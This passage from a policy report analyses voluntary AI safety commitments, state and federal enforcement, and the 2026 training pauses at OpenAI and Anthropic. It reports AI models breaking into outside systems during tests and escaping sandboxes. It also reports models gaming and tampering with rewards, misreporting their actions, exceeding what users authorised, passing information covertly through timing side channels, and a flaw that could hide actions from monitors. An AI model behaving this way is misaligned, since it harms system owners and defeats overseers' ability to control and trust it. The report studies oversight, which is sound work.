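These scores measure what companies wrote, not how they behave, and the researchers relied on their own judgement in scoring. A careful company may write a vague policy, but an outsider can't show that a company broke a promise to "consider" something. The researchers also note that several companies compare their risks with those of competitors. If each allows itself to match the least careful company, standards could fall across the industry without anyone breaking a rule.

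Parts of the study are already out of date. Anthropic has since removed its pause pledge. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework after finding that a new model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new text may well be stricter, since OpenAI was also adding monitoring. Still, both companies moved to change their rules just as their models approached the point where those rules would have begun to constrain them.

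### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a one-page agreement with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and with Greg Brockman for OpenAI. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred name for AI, describes four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and after release. The text mentions cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
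2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board reviews the findings and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The first clause applies to training, which most government powers barely cover. But the company promises only to find problems and resolve them promptly. None of the four clauses requires it to stop a training run or withhold a model, however bad the findings are.

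The third clause could add the most, because an outsider may report what an employee would rather not. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the text doesn't define independence, set qualifications for auditors or require anyone to publish the results. The company can therefore choose the auditor, pay for the audit and keep the report to itself. A good auditor might still do useful work on those terms, but the public would have to rely on the company's account of it.

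The fourth clause's committee, which would only review reports, would add little at OpenAI, where a safety committee can already halt a release. At Meta and SpaceX, the committee would consist of directors whom Zuckerberg or Musk can replace.

The Accord is not legally binding. It has no penalties, and no federal agency has a legal duty to supervise compliance. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the companies were already taking some of the steps. Congress could later make the commitments binding, and the Accord itself states that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

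Earlier promises show how much such agreements depend on the president who arranged them. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies. After Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked 16 of the signatories whether they would keep them, and only some said they would, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Declining to comment does not prove that a company dropped its commitments, but the companies plainly had less to gain from reaffirming promises to a departing president.

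On 3 December officials met the six companies and agreed dates for carrying out the Accord. CNA (2026) reports the White House's account:

- By 31 December 2026, the companies will form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, they will have minimum standards for those controls. They will also "aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance.

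The dates make the Accord easier to check, since anyone can ask a company in January who its auditor is. But an auditor hired at the end of December could hardly finish a serious examination of a frontier lab within a month, so the first committee meetings will probably cover plans and appointments, with little discussion of whether the controls work.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October to coordinate AI policy and recommend how the government should oversee the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. He also runs the working group on the Accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon.

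The Force has shown that it expects companies to report and repair failures. MeriTalk (2026) reports that Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website during testing. Clayton said the government immediately told Anthropic to help those affected, fix its systems and prevent a repeat. He did not say it had asked Anthropic to stop testing or training.

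Michael is designing the system through which developers will warn the government of break-ins, jailbreaks and similar problems. Officials could then learn of these problems much sooner. But Michael also wrote the memorandum that labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a developer may hesitate to give bad news to an official who has used its conduct against it. Mandatory reporting, which the Force is considering, would make it harder for developers to withhold such news.

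The Super Intelligence Force has no published power to halt a model. According to CNA, Clayton said the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that these agencies would have to use existing law and that the Force's first meeting did not discuss new rules.

The Force's 120-day period began when it adopted its charter on 15 October, so it ends on 12 February 2027. MeriTalk describes the 120 days as the deadline for sending recommendations to the president, but CNA reports that the Force itself was set up for 120 days. If CNA is right and Trump does not extend it, the Force, which oversees the Accord, will dissolve less than two weeks after the companies' last target date.

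### How long a voluntary promise should last

A simple game-theory model can be used to estimate when a promise like the Accord will hold. Suppose good relations with the government are worth v to a developer in each period, because they bring contracts, permits and protection from harsher rules. If the developer breaks its promise, it makes a one-time gain, but the government ends the cooperation and it loses v in every later period.

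People usually care less about later periods than about the present one. Let d be the weight the developer gives to the next period, where 1 would mean it cares about that period as much as this one. The period after that has a weight of d × d, and so on. The total loss from breaking the promise is therefore

v × d + v × d² + v × d³ + … = v × d/(1−d).

A developer keeps its promise as long as it would gain less than this total by breaking it. If v is 10 and d is 0.9, the limit is 9 divided by 0.1, or 90. If d falls to 0.8 while good relations are still worth 10 each period, the limit is 8 divided by 0.2, or 40. A developer that could gain 60 by rushing out a dangerous model would keep its promise in the first case and break it in the second.

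The value of d also depends on how likely the relationship is to continue. Suppose a developer with a d of 0.9 learns that the government has a one-in-ten chance each period of losing interest for good. Its effective d becomes 0.81, and the limit drops from 90 to about 43. A task force that may soon expire, or a president who often changes his mind, could weaken a promise in this way. Secrecy could weaken it too. If the government notices the breach one period late, the limit in the original example falls from 90 to 81.

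The calculation assumes that the government wants the developer to keep its promise, but both may prefer to drop it. Suppose the promise costs the developer 6 a year in delayed sales. Dropping it would give the government a net benefit of 2 from faster growth and better military tools, but would expose everyone else to extra risk worth 20 a year. The developer and the government would both gain, so neither would punish the other and the limit of 90 would not matter. The public would lose more than twice what they gained, but it can't veto the change because it is not a party to the agreement.

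Voters can later punish a government that lets developers break their promises, which gives it some reason to enforce them. But voters first have to learn that the government and the developer have dropped a promise, and care about it more than the other issues in an election. A promise that protects the public is therefore more secure if someone outside the agreement can enforce it. The European Commission could do this for some commitments inside the EU. In the United States, the possible enforcers are state governments, federal regulators, investors and private groups.

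### What state laws can enforce

California's SB 53 turns part of a developer's safety policy into a legal duty. Since January 2026, the largest developers have had to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Only the state attorney general can sue over a violation, although employees can sue if a company retaliates against them for reporting a danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter. The fine therefore matters less than the embarrassment, unless a court counts many violations.

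SB 53 gives the attorney general no power to halt a model. A developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law can therefore be used against a company that secretly ignores a promise to pause, but it does little about one that openly deletes the promise. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, and vague policies will make that harder to settle.

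Developers have also separated their legal duties from their broader promises. Anthropic meets its legal requirements through its Frontier Compliance Framework and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that applies the relevant parts of its safety policy to legal requirements and leaves practices that go beyond them in the older policy. The attorney general could argue that both of a company's documents are enforceable, but the company would probably answer that only the one written for the law is.

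New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and private citizens cannot sue. The bill the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor, so the final law has no equivalent power to keep a model off the market.

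An Illinois law goes further in checking compliance by requiring outside audits. An audit can uncover a broken promise that the attorney general would otherwise miss, which addresses the main weakness of laws that rely on companies' own reports. But an auditor can only report a failure, so the state would still have to bring a case. Laws of this kind normally lead to fines rather than an order to stop.

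All three laws could also fall to the federal effort to override state AI laws.

### The Federal Trade Commission and investors

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A developer that advertises a safeguard it does not use could be deceiving its customers. The FTC would have a weak case against Anthropic for withdrawing its pause pledge, because the company announced and explained the change. The FTC would have a better case if it could show that a company had ignored a pledge while still advertising it.

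Only the FTC can sue under this law. It usually cannot fine a company for a first offence, but it can seek an order governing the company's future conduct, and each violation of that order can cost the company more than $50,000. It can also ask a federal court for an injunction. A consumer-protection case can end with the destruction of a model, as in 2021, when the photo app Everalbum settled with the FTC by agreeing to delete facial-recognition models built from its users' pictures. But Everalbum was a small company that had misused personal data, and stopping a leading developer's main product over a broken safety promise would be much harder.

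The FTC is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) expects the agency to demand documents and testimony from executives. That evidence could show whether the companies followed their published policies, even if the case never reaches a judge. Ferguson, who opened the investigation, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, so he could use the FTC's legal powers to support the Accord. But he works closely with a White House that rejects slowing down, and he has warned against companies using safety concerns to win rules that shut out competitors.

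Securities law protects investors from false statements. The Securities and Exchange Commission can seek fines and ask a court to ban an executive from running listed companies, which might worry a chief executive more than a fine the company pays. Shareholders can sue for their losses. People who bought shares in Anthropic's public offering have an especially strong position if its prospectus contained an important false statement, because they need not prove that the company meant to deceive them.

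These rules encourage companies to be honest about safety but do not require them to be safe. A company can protect itself by warning investors of a danger, and can then continue to create it. Courts also tend to dismiss claims based on a company's vague hopes, and Anthropic now describes many of its safety goals as public targets instead of hard commitments. Even a successful claim would normally end with payments to investors, who may have lost money because the company was too careful or not careful enough.

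### Lawsuits that ask a court to stop development

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and harming children. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The following month, eight more states sued OpenAI, seeking financial penalties and an order barring it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reported that Florida's request was still pending in mid-November.

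OpenAI answered Florida partly by saying that it had already paused training its most capable models. That may make an order seem less urgent to the judge. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses, whereas it would need the court's permission to end a court-ordered one.

On 12 November four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, brought a broader case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that they want an immediate injunction barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model. The order would also cover systems built to improve themselves without human oversight, according to Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*. Of the legal routes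 in the United States, this case comes closest to an industry-wide halt.

The nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law, which also covers practices that are illegal under other laws. They argue that the companies create a public nuisance, endanger the integrity of computer systems and violate the state's policy of developing AI safely. They do not have to show that a company broke a promise, so a developer could not defeat the case by rewriting its safety policy.

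Private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. These groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats posed by AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The argument has a reasonable chance, because California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that a medical association could sue after diverting staff time. If the groups win, they can't collect damages, but the judge can order the companies to change their conduct.

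Persuading a judge to stop development will be much harder. The past incidents the plaintiffs cite could support an order for better security at the companies responsible, but a ban on all stronger models rests mainly on harm that has not happened yet. The judge would also need a workable definition of "more capable", since a model might be better at mathematics and worse at writing. California courts can decline such a case if they think lawmakers or regulators should decide it, and the companies will surely argue that SB 53 is the legislature's answer. The companies may also dispute whether a California judge can stop training at data centres in other states.

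The nonprofits have unusually helpful evidence, because executives at several of these companies have warned that AI could destroy civilisation. The complaint also cites a 10 November filing in which Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. But a judge may see such statements as general warnings about AI rather than admissions about a particular product. Even if the judge granted the injunction, the companies would appeal at once and ask a higher court to suspend it, and developers outside the case could keep training in the meantime.

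## What happened when labs paused on their own in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training in the summer of 2026, apparently without a government order. OpenAI stopped again in September and then gave up a planned release. Training resumed within weeks each time, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to continue.

Most of the stopped work was reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which the developer gives a model practice tasks and rewards it for succeeding. The model does these tasks in "environments", often simulated computers where it can write and run code. This stage is unusually risky because a capable model may escape from its environment into real systems.

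| Case | What stopped | How long | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | RL on its newest models meant for release | Two weeks | Better isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI, September | RL and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Escape tests, repairs and no live internet |
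| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The release planned for October | For good | None, but OpenAI kept the base model for further training |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity tests and higher-risk RL on unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some RL | New monitoring, and human review of some environments |
| Meta, Muse | A release | Unclear | Unclear |

### OpenAI's summer pause

In July OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. It also had early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI gave both as reasons for slowing down.

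OpenAI first switched off its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting that work resume. It also stopped RL for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, though it did not give the exact start date. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold while smaller runs tested the new safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), that run restarted on 28 August, but on 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experiments.

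Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI continued its other research and its work on customer products during the pause. The pause did not affect the models already on sale.

OpenAI also delayed Astra's release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of this plan. But the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market less than two months earlier, so OpenAI had a good reason to act before anyone asked. It released Astra in September, with tighter limits on the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

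OpenAI did not say who had decided to stop or to restart. Neither of its posts mentions the Safety and Security Committee, the body that can halt a release. OpenAI did describe a new rule for smaller stops. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is fairly close to the cord in Toyota's factories, though OpenAI did not say whether it protects employees who stop a run from blame.

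### The September pause

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI says it contained the incident. The company stopped RL training and internal use of its frontier models, then resumed both on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

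During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* describes an experiment in which agents in separate environments, with no network connection, exchanged information through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses before restarting. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and gives them stored copies of web pages instead.

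OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. Unless OpenAI had told them privately, regulators and competitors could have believed during those weeks that its most advanced training was still paused.

A day before the announcement, two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, published the results of a pilot review they did at OpenAI earlier in the year. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). No outsider appears to have confirmed that OpenAI's defences were good enough before training resumed.

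### The release OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September, while training was still on hold, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had misreported its own actions more often than its predecessor and gone beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

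Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra is OpenAI's most convincing act of restraint in 2026, because the company acted on test results instead of waiting for customers to suffer. The timing was also awkward, since OpenAI was about to hold its annual developer conference and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 that same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. But OpenAI might have cancelled the model for commercial reasons alone, because a model that misleads customers about its work and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of what the company would do with a dangerous model that customers loved.

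OpenAI had another, cheaper model ready, GPT-6.1 Sol, and released it at the conference, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company then released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, less than seven weeks after training resumed.

OpenAI rated both new models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra is also its first public model rated High for speeding up the development of new AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). After the pauses, OpenAI therefore released a model that was, by its own measure, riskier in at least one respect than any it had sold before. OpenAI says it added monitoring and stricter filters in response to the higher risk.

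### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic's summer pause also followed incidents in testing. On 30 July the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems three times during cybersecurity tests, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported another incident on 4 August. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their abilities.

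Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, reports that the company halted external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It also stopped training unreleased models in its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, though the pause did not cover its other environments.

Before restarting, Anthropic built a classifier to detect a model that aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked outside testers to keep models off the internet by default and to monitor each run live. By 31 August the tests and most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed human review.

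*Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, judges this pause smaller than OpenAI's. It also points out that Anthropic reported no model had compromised systems outside its sandboxes, the isolated spaces where models run, but did not say that none had tried.

Anthropic has some evidence that fixing its training environments was worth a delay. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models could cheat to earn rewards. In simulations, that model would break out of its sandbox, attack other organisations' systems and tamper with its own rewards. Before this training, the model behaved much better, as did several of Anthropic's public models. Anthropic designed and judged the experiment itself, and another AI model simulated the systems under attack, so the result needs independent confirmation.

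Anthropic planned an independent review by METR but resumed most of the work before that review. Anthropic later admitted that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

Anthropic had also interrupted work before any of these incidents became public. In February it discarded three days of RL on its Mythos Preview model because the model had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month because it was producing new ones faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than a tenth of the environments it was using. The freeze was long compared with other pauses in 2026, but Anthropic did not say that training stopped.

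That spring the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* notes that around the same time the company decided not to release Mythos to the public because of cybersecurity concerns. Two months later it began selling Fable 5 to the public, with added safeguards.

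Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had also delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta has disclosed that its models reached real organisations' systems during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. It is unclear whether these incidents caused the delay, how long it lasted or who decided to end it. Google and xAI do not seem to have announced a comparable pause.

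### What the pauses cost

OpenAI said its summer measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. By comparison, Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic spent roughly $49 million a day on computing in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's larger costs were probably engineers' time and delayed models. Its new monitoring is also an ongoing cost, adding roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

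The effect on sales is harder to see. OpenAI is still private and has not published accounts for those weeks. Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, which included its pause, but the pause is unlikely to explain much of the slowdown. It affected unreleased models, so it could have reduced sales only by delaying a launch. Mowshowitz, who blames the slowdown mainly on weaker models, wrote in thezvi that Claude Opus 5.5 had since put the company back in the lead, at least until GPT-6.2 arrived. Reuters reported that Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 on 22 September, about three weeks after it said most of its RL had resumed.

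The launch came two days into OpenAI's second pause, and Sonnet 5.5 followed six days later. OpenAI stayed paused while its main competitor released two models, which is a small test of whether a lab will keep to a pause under competition. But OpenAI could still sell its existing products, and it released GPT-6.1 Sol in the same period. If GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the cancelled model, customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer than OpenAI had planned.

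The pauses do not seem to have deterred investors. Anthropic had described its pauses publicly well before its November listing, and the Hindustan Times reported that the company's shares still rose more than 34 per cent on the first day. Most of the paused work had resumed more than two months before the listing, so the rise shows little about how shareholders would react to a pause without an end date.

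None of this gives a reliable estimate of the losses from a longer stop, which can't be calculated by scaling up the losses from two weeks. A developer can make up for two lost weeks by moving people to repairs and other research and catching up later, but it can't do that for a year. Customers may stay through a short delay but leave all at once when a competitor's model is clearly better, and researchers may leave with them.

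The summer pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic probably also overlapped. Both companies were holding back RL in the weeks after the July incidents, so neither gave the other much of a head start. A developer that stopped alone for a year would not have that protection.

### Restraint or repair?

Reactions to OpenAI's August announcement were divided. Gina Neff, who directs a technology and democracy centre at Cambridge, called it "the case for safety by press release" and questioned whether companies' own precautions are enough without government supervision. Mowshowitz said he was "very happy to see this", but added that the details and follow-through would matter (tbreak quotes both).

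Mowshowitz's view has some merit. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run when it could have continued, and it cancelled a new flagship model just before an event for the developers who would have used it. Anthropic took engineers off products that earn money. Before 2026, people could reasonably doubt that a leading lab would interrupt its most valuable work. These companies have the technical means to stop, and their managers have been willing to lose several weeks.

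The training pauses look more like repairs. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped mainly because their models had accessed systems they should not have, and they restarted as they finished the fixes. This shows that the companies can stop training, but not that they would stop for a year because a model might be dangerous. Neither company has said that it stopped because it doubted whether anyone could control the next generation of models, a concern that would call for a much longer halt.

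The labs also judged their own repairs. OpenAI had strengthened its network controls by late August, yet a model got past its restrictions in September. The later stop may show that its staff had become quicker to react, but it also shows that their earlier judgement of the repairs was at least partly wrong. Anthropic admits that its human reviewers sometimes made a similar mistake, dismissing warnings about flawed environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in training for longer.

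OpenAI had already followed this pattern with a model built for long tasks. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI stopped using the model internally after some unsafe behaviour, then allowed limited use under new controls, which it later adjusted itself.

The pauses would have been much better evidence if there had been an outside check before each restart. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that independent evaluators "can look and warn, but not stop". At OpenAI in October, METR and Redwood could do even less, because they had not verified the fixes. A developer could let such a group inspect the fixes and publish its opinion before training resumes, without giving it a veto. This would add some days to a short pause, but others could then judge whether the danger had passed or the company had become impatient.

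### Amodei's promise on listing day

When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, Amodei promised that the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems, taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe and would remain under human control. He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." He also said that the listing had strengthened the company's finances and, with them, its resolve.

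Anthropic's prospectus had been less reassuring. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company will not slow down while its rivals continue.

A distinction Anthropic drew in August may explain the difference. It wrote that pacing within one company means putting safety before speed when the two conflict, while pacing across the industry means that companies and governments coordinate so that nobody gains by being careless. Amodei was probably promising to hold back a particular model until Anthropic thought it was safe, not to slow the company's overall progress while others continue.

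Both statements can be true for a delay of a few weeks, but they would conflict if Anthropic needed a year to make a model safe while OpenAI kept releasing new ones. Amodei did not say which test result would stop a model, or who outside the company would confirm that it was ready. The prospectus is probably the better guide to a long delay, even though companies tend to overstate risks in prospectuses. Anthropic's written safety policy supports this reading, since its main promise to delay lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

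## Could the labs agree to slow down together?

A developer that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival. An agreement among the developers could prevent that, but each would have to believe that the others were keeping it, and competition law may forbid the most important kind of agreement.

### Two labs, two games

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show what an agreement to slow down would need. Suppose two labs each choose whether to race or to pace, which means holding back new capabilities until safety work catches up. The table gives a score to each outcome for the labs. In the "rivalry" column, the labs care mostly about being ahead. In the "shared danger" column, they also fear a disaster that would hurt both, so winning is worth less.

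| What the labs do | Rivalry | Shared danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 3 each | 4 each |
| One races while the other paces | 4 for the racer, 0 for the pacer | 3 for the racer, 0 for the pacer |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

Under rivalry, racing is always the better choice. If the other lab paces, racing scores 4 and pacing scores 3. If the other lab races, racing scores 1 and pacing scores 0. Both labs therefore race and score 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios called the labs' position. A promise to pace doesn't help on its own, because each lab gains by breaking it whatever the other does. If a regulator takes 2 points from any lab that races, pacing becomes the better choice in both cases. It scores 3 against racing's 2 if the other lab paces, and 0 against −1 if the other lab races.

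Under shared danger, a lab would rather pace alongside a rival (a score of 4) than race ahead of it (3). But pacing while the rival races scores 0, and racing when both race scores 1, so the choice depends on the probability p that the rival will pace. Pacing scores 4p on average, and racing scores 3p + (1 − p). Pacing is at least as good if 4p ≥ 1 + 2p, which means the rival must be at least 50 per cent likely to pace. The labs can therefore slow down together without any penalty if they trust each other, but otherwise they will race even though neither wants to. They need assurance, a reliable way to see what the other is doing.

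A lab's announcement that it will pace gives its rival little assurance. A lab that secretly plans to race scores 3 instead of 1 if it persuades its rival to pace, so it also has a reason to sound cautious.

Trust is also harder to build among more companies. Suppose there are five labs, and one racer spoils the result for the rest. If each of the other four is 80 per cent likely to pace, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, so the fifth lab should race. It should pace only if each of the others is more than about 84 per cent likely to do so.

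A penalty of more than 1 makes pacing the better choice in both games, but the labs' assurances to each other work only when they share the danger. Lawmakers who can impose a large enough penalty therefore don't need to know how much the labs really fear a disaster, but labs that have only each other's word do need to know.

### Coordinated pausing and the employees' letter

In September 2023, *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposed a detailed scheme in which developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training it, stop work on similar models, restrict access to similar ones already on sale and hold back related research. The other developers would be told, and would do the same with their similar models. They would all resume only after the danger had been analysed, protections had been put in place and the models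 had been shown to meet a safety threshold.

The scheme comes in four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or they could sign an agreement to pause. For assurance, they could hire the same auditor to test all their models and warn every developer if a model failed. A law could also require the tests and the pause, and enforce both.

Alaga and Schuett did not settle how dangerous a model must be or which other models count as similar. Both questions would have mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI said its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Under the 2023 scheme, Anthropic and Google might have had to stop work on their own best models, and someone would have had to decide whether those models were similar enough to Astra. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training that summer, but nothing published suggests that they had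 agreed with each other to do so.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark among the signers. A copy of the list saved on 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. The programmer Simon Willison gives a higher total of 1,324 and includes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

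*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signers of an open letter wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, though they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter, reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (thezvi), describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and a lack of technical and governance tools for pacing the whole frontier. Signing required almost nothing of the companies, so the letter is weak evidence that they would accept a limit. It is better evidence that many of the people building the models see a problem their employers can't solve separately.

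In a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws urged the labs to start working together. They wrote that coordinating the pace of AI development was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### Amodei's three steps

Eight days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The Hugging Face attack had also convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought that even one or two extra years of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

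1. Embedded evaluators. Each developer gives outside experts lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Democratic coordination. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

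Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei called it the key to verifying any promise to pace AI development. The second step is an agreement to slow down. He warned that some useful forms of it were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support, but he did not want to wait for new laws. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" in the meantime.

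None of this amounts to an industry-wide halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

The other chief executives gave Amodei's plan only partial support. Altman agreed on the need to pace development and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the full plan. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding releases does little about Amodei's worry that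 AI inside the labs is speeding up its own development. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction right but the details unfinished.

### What the labs have done since

Anthropic has carried out much of the first step. On 15 October it announced that six employees of the safety group METR had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public. METR can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

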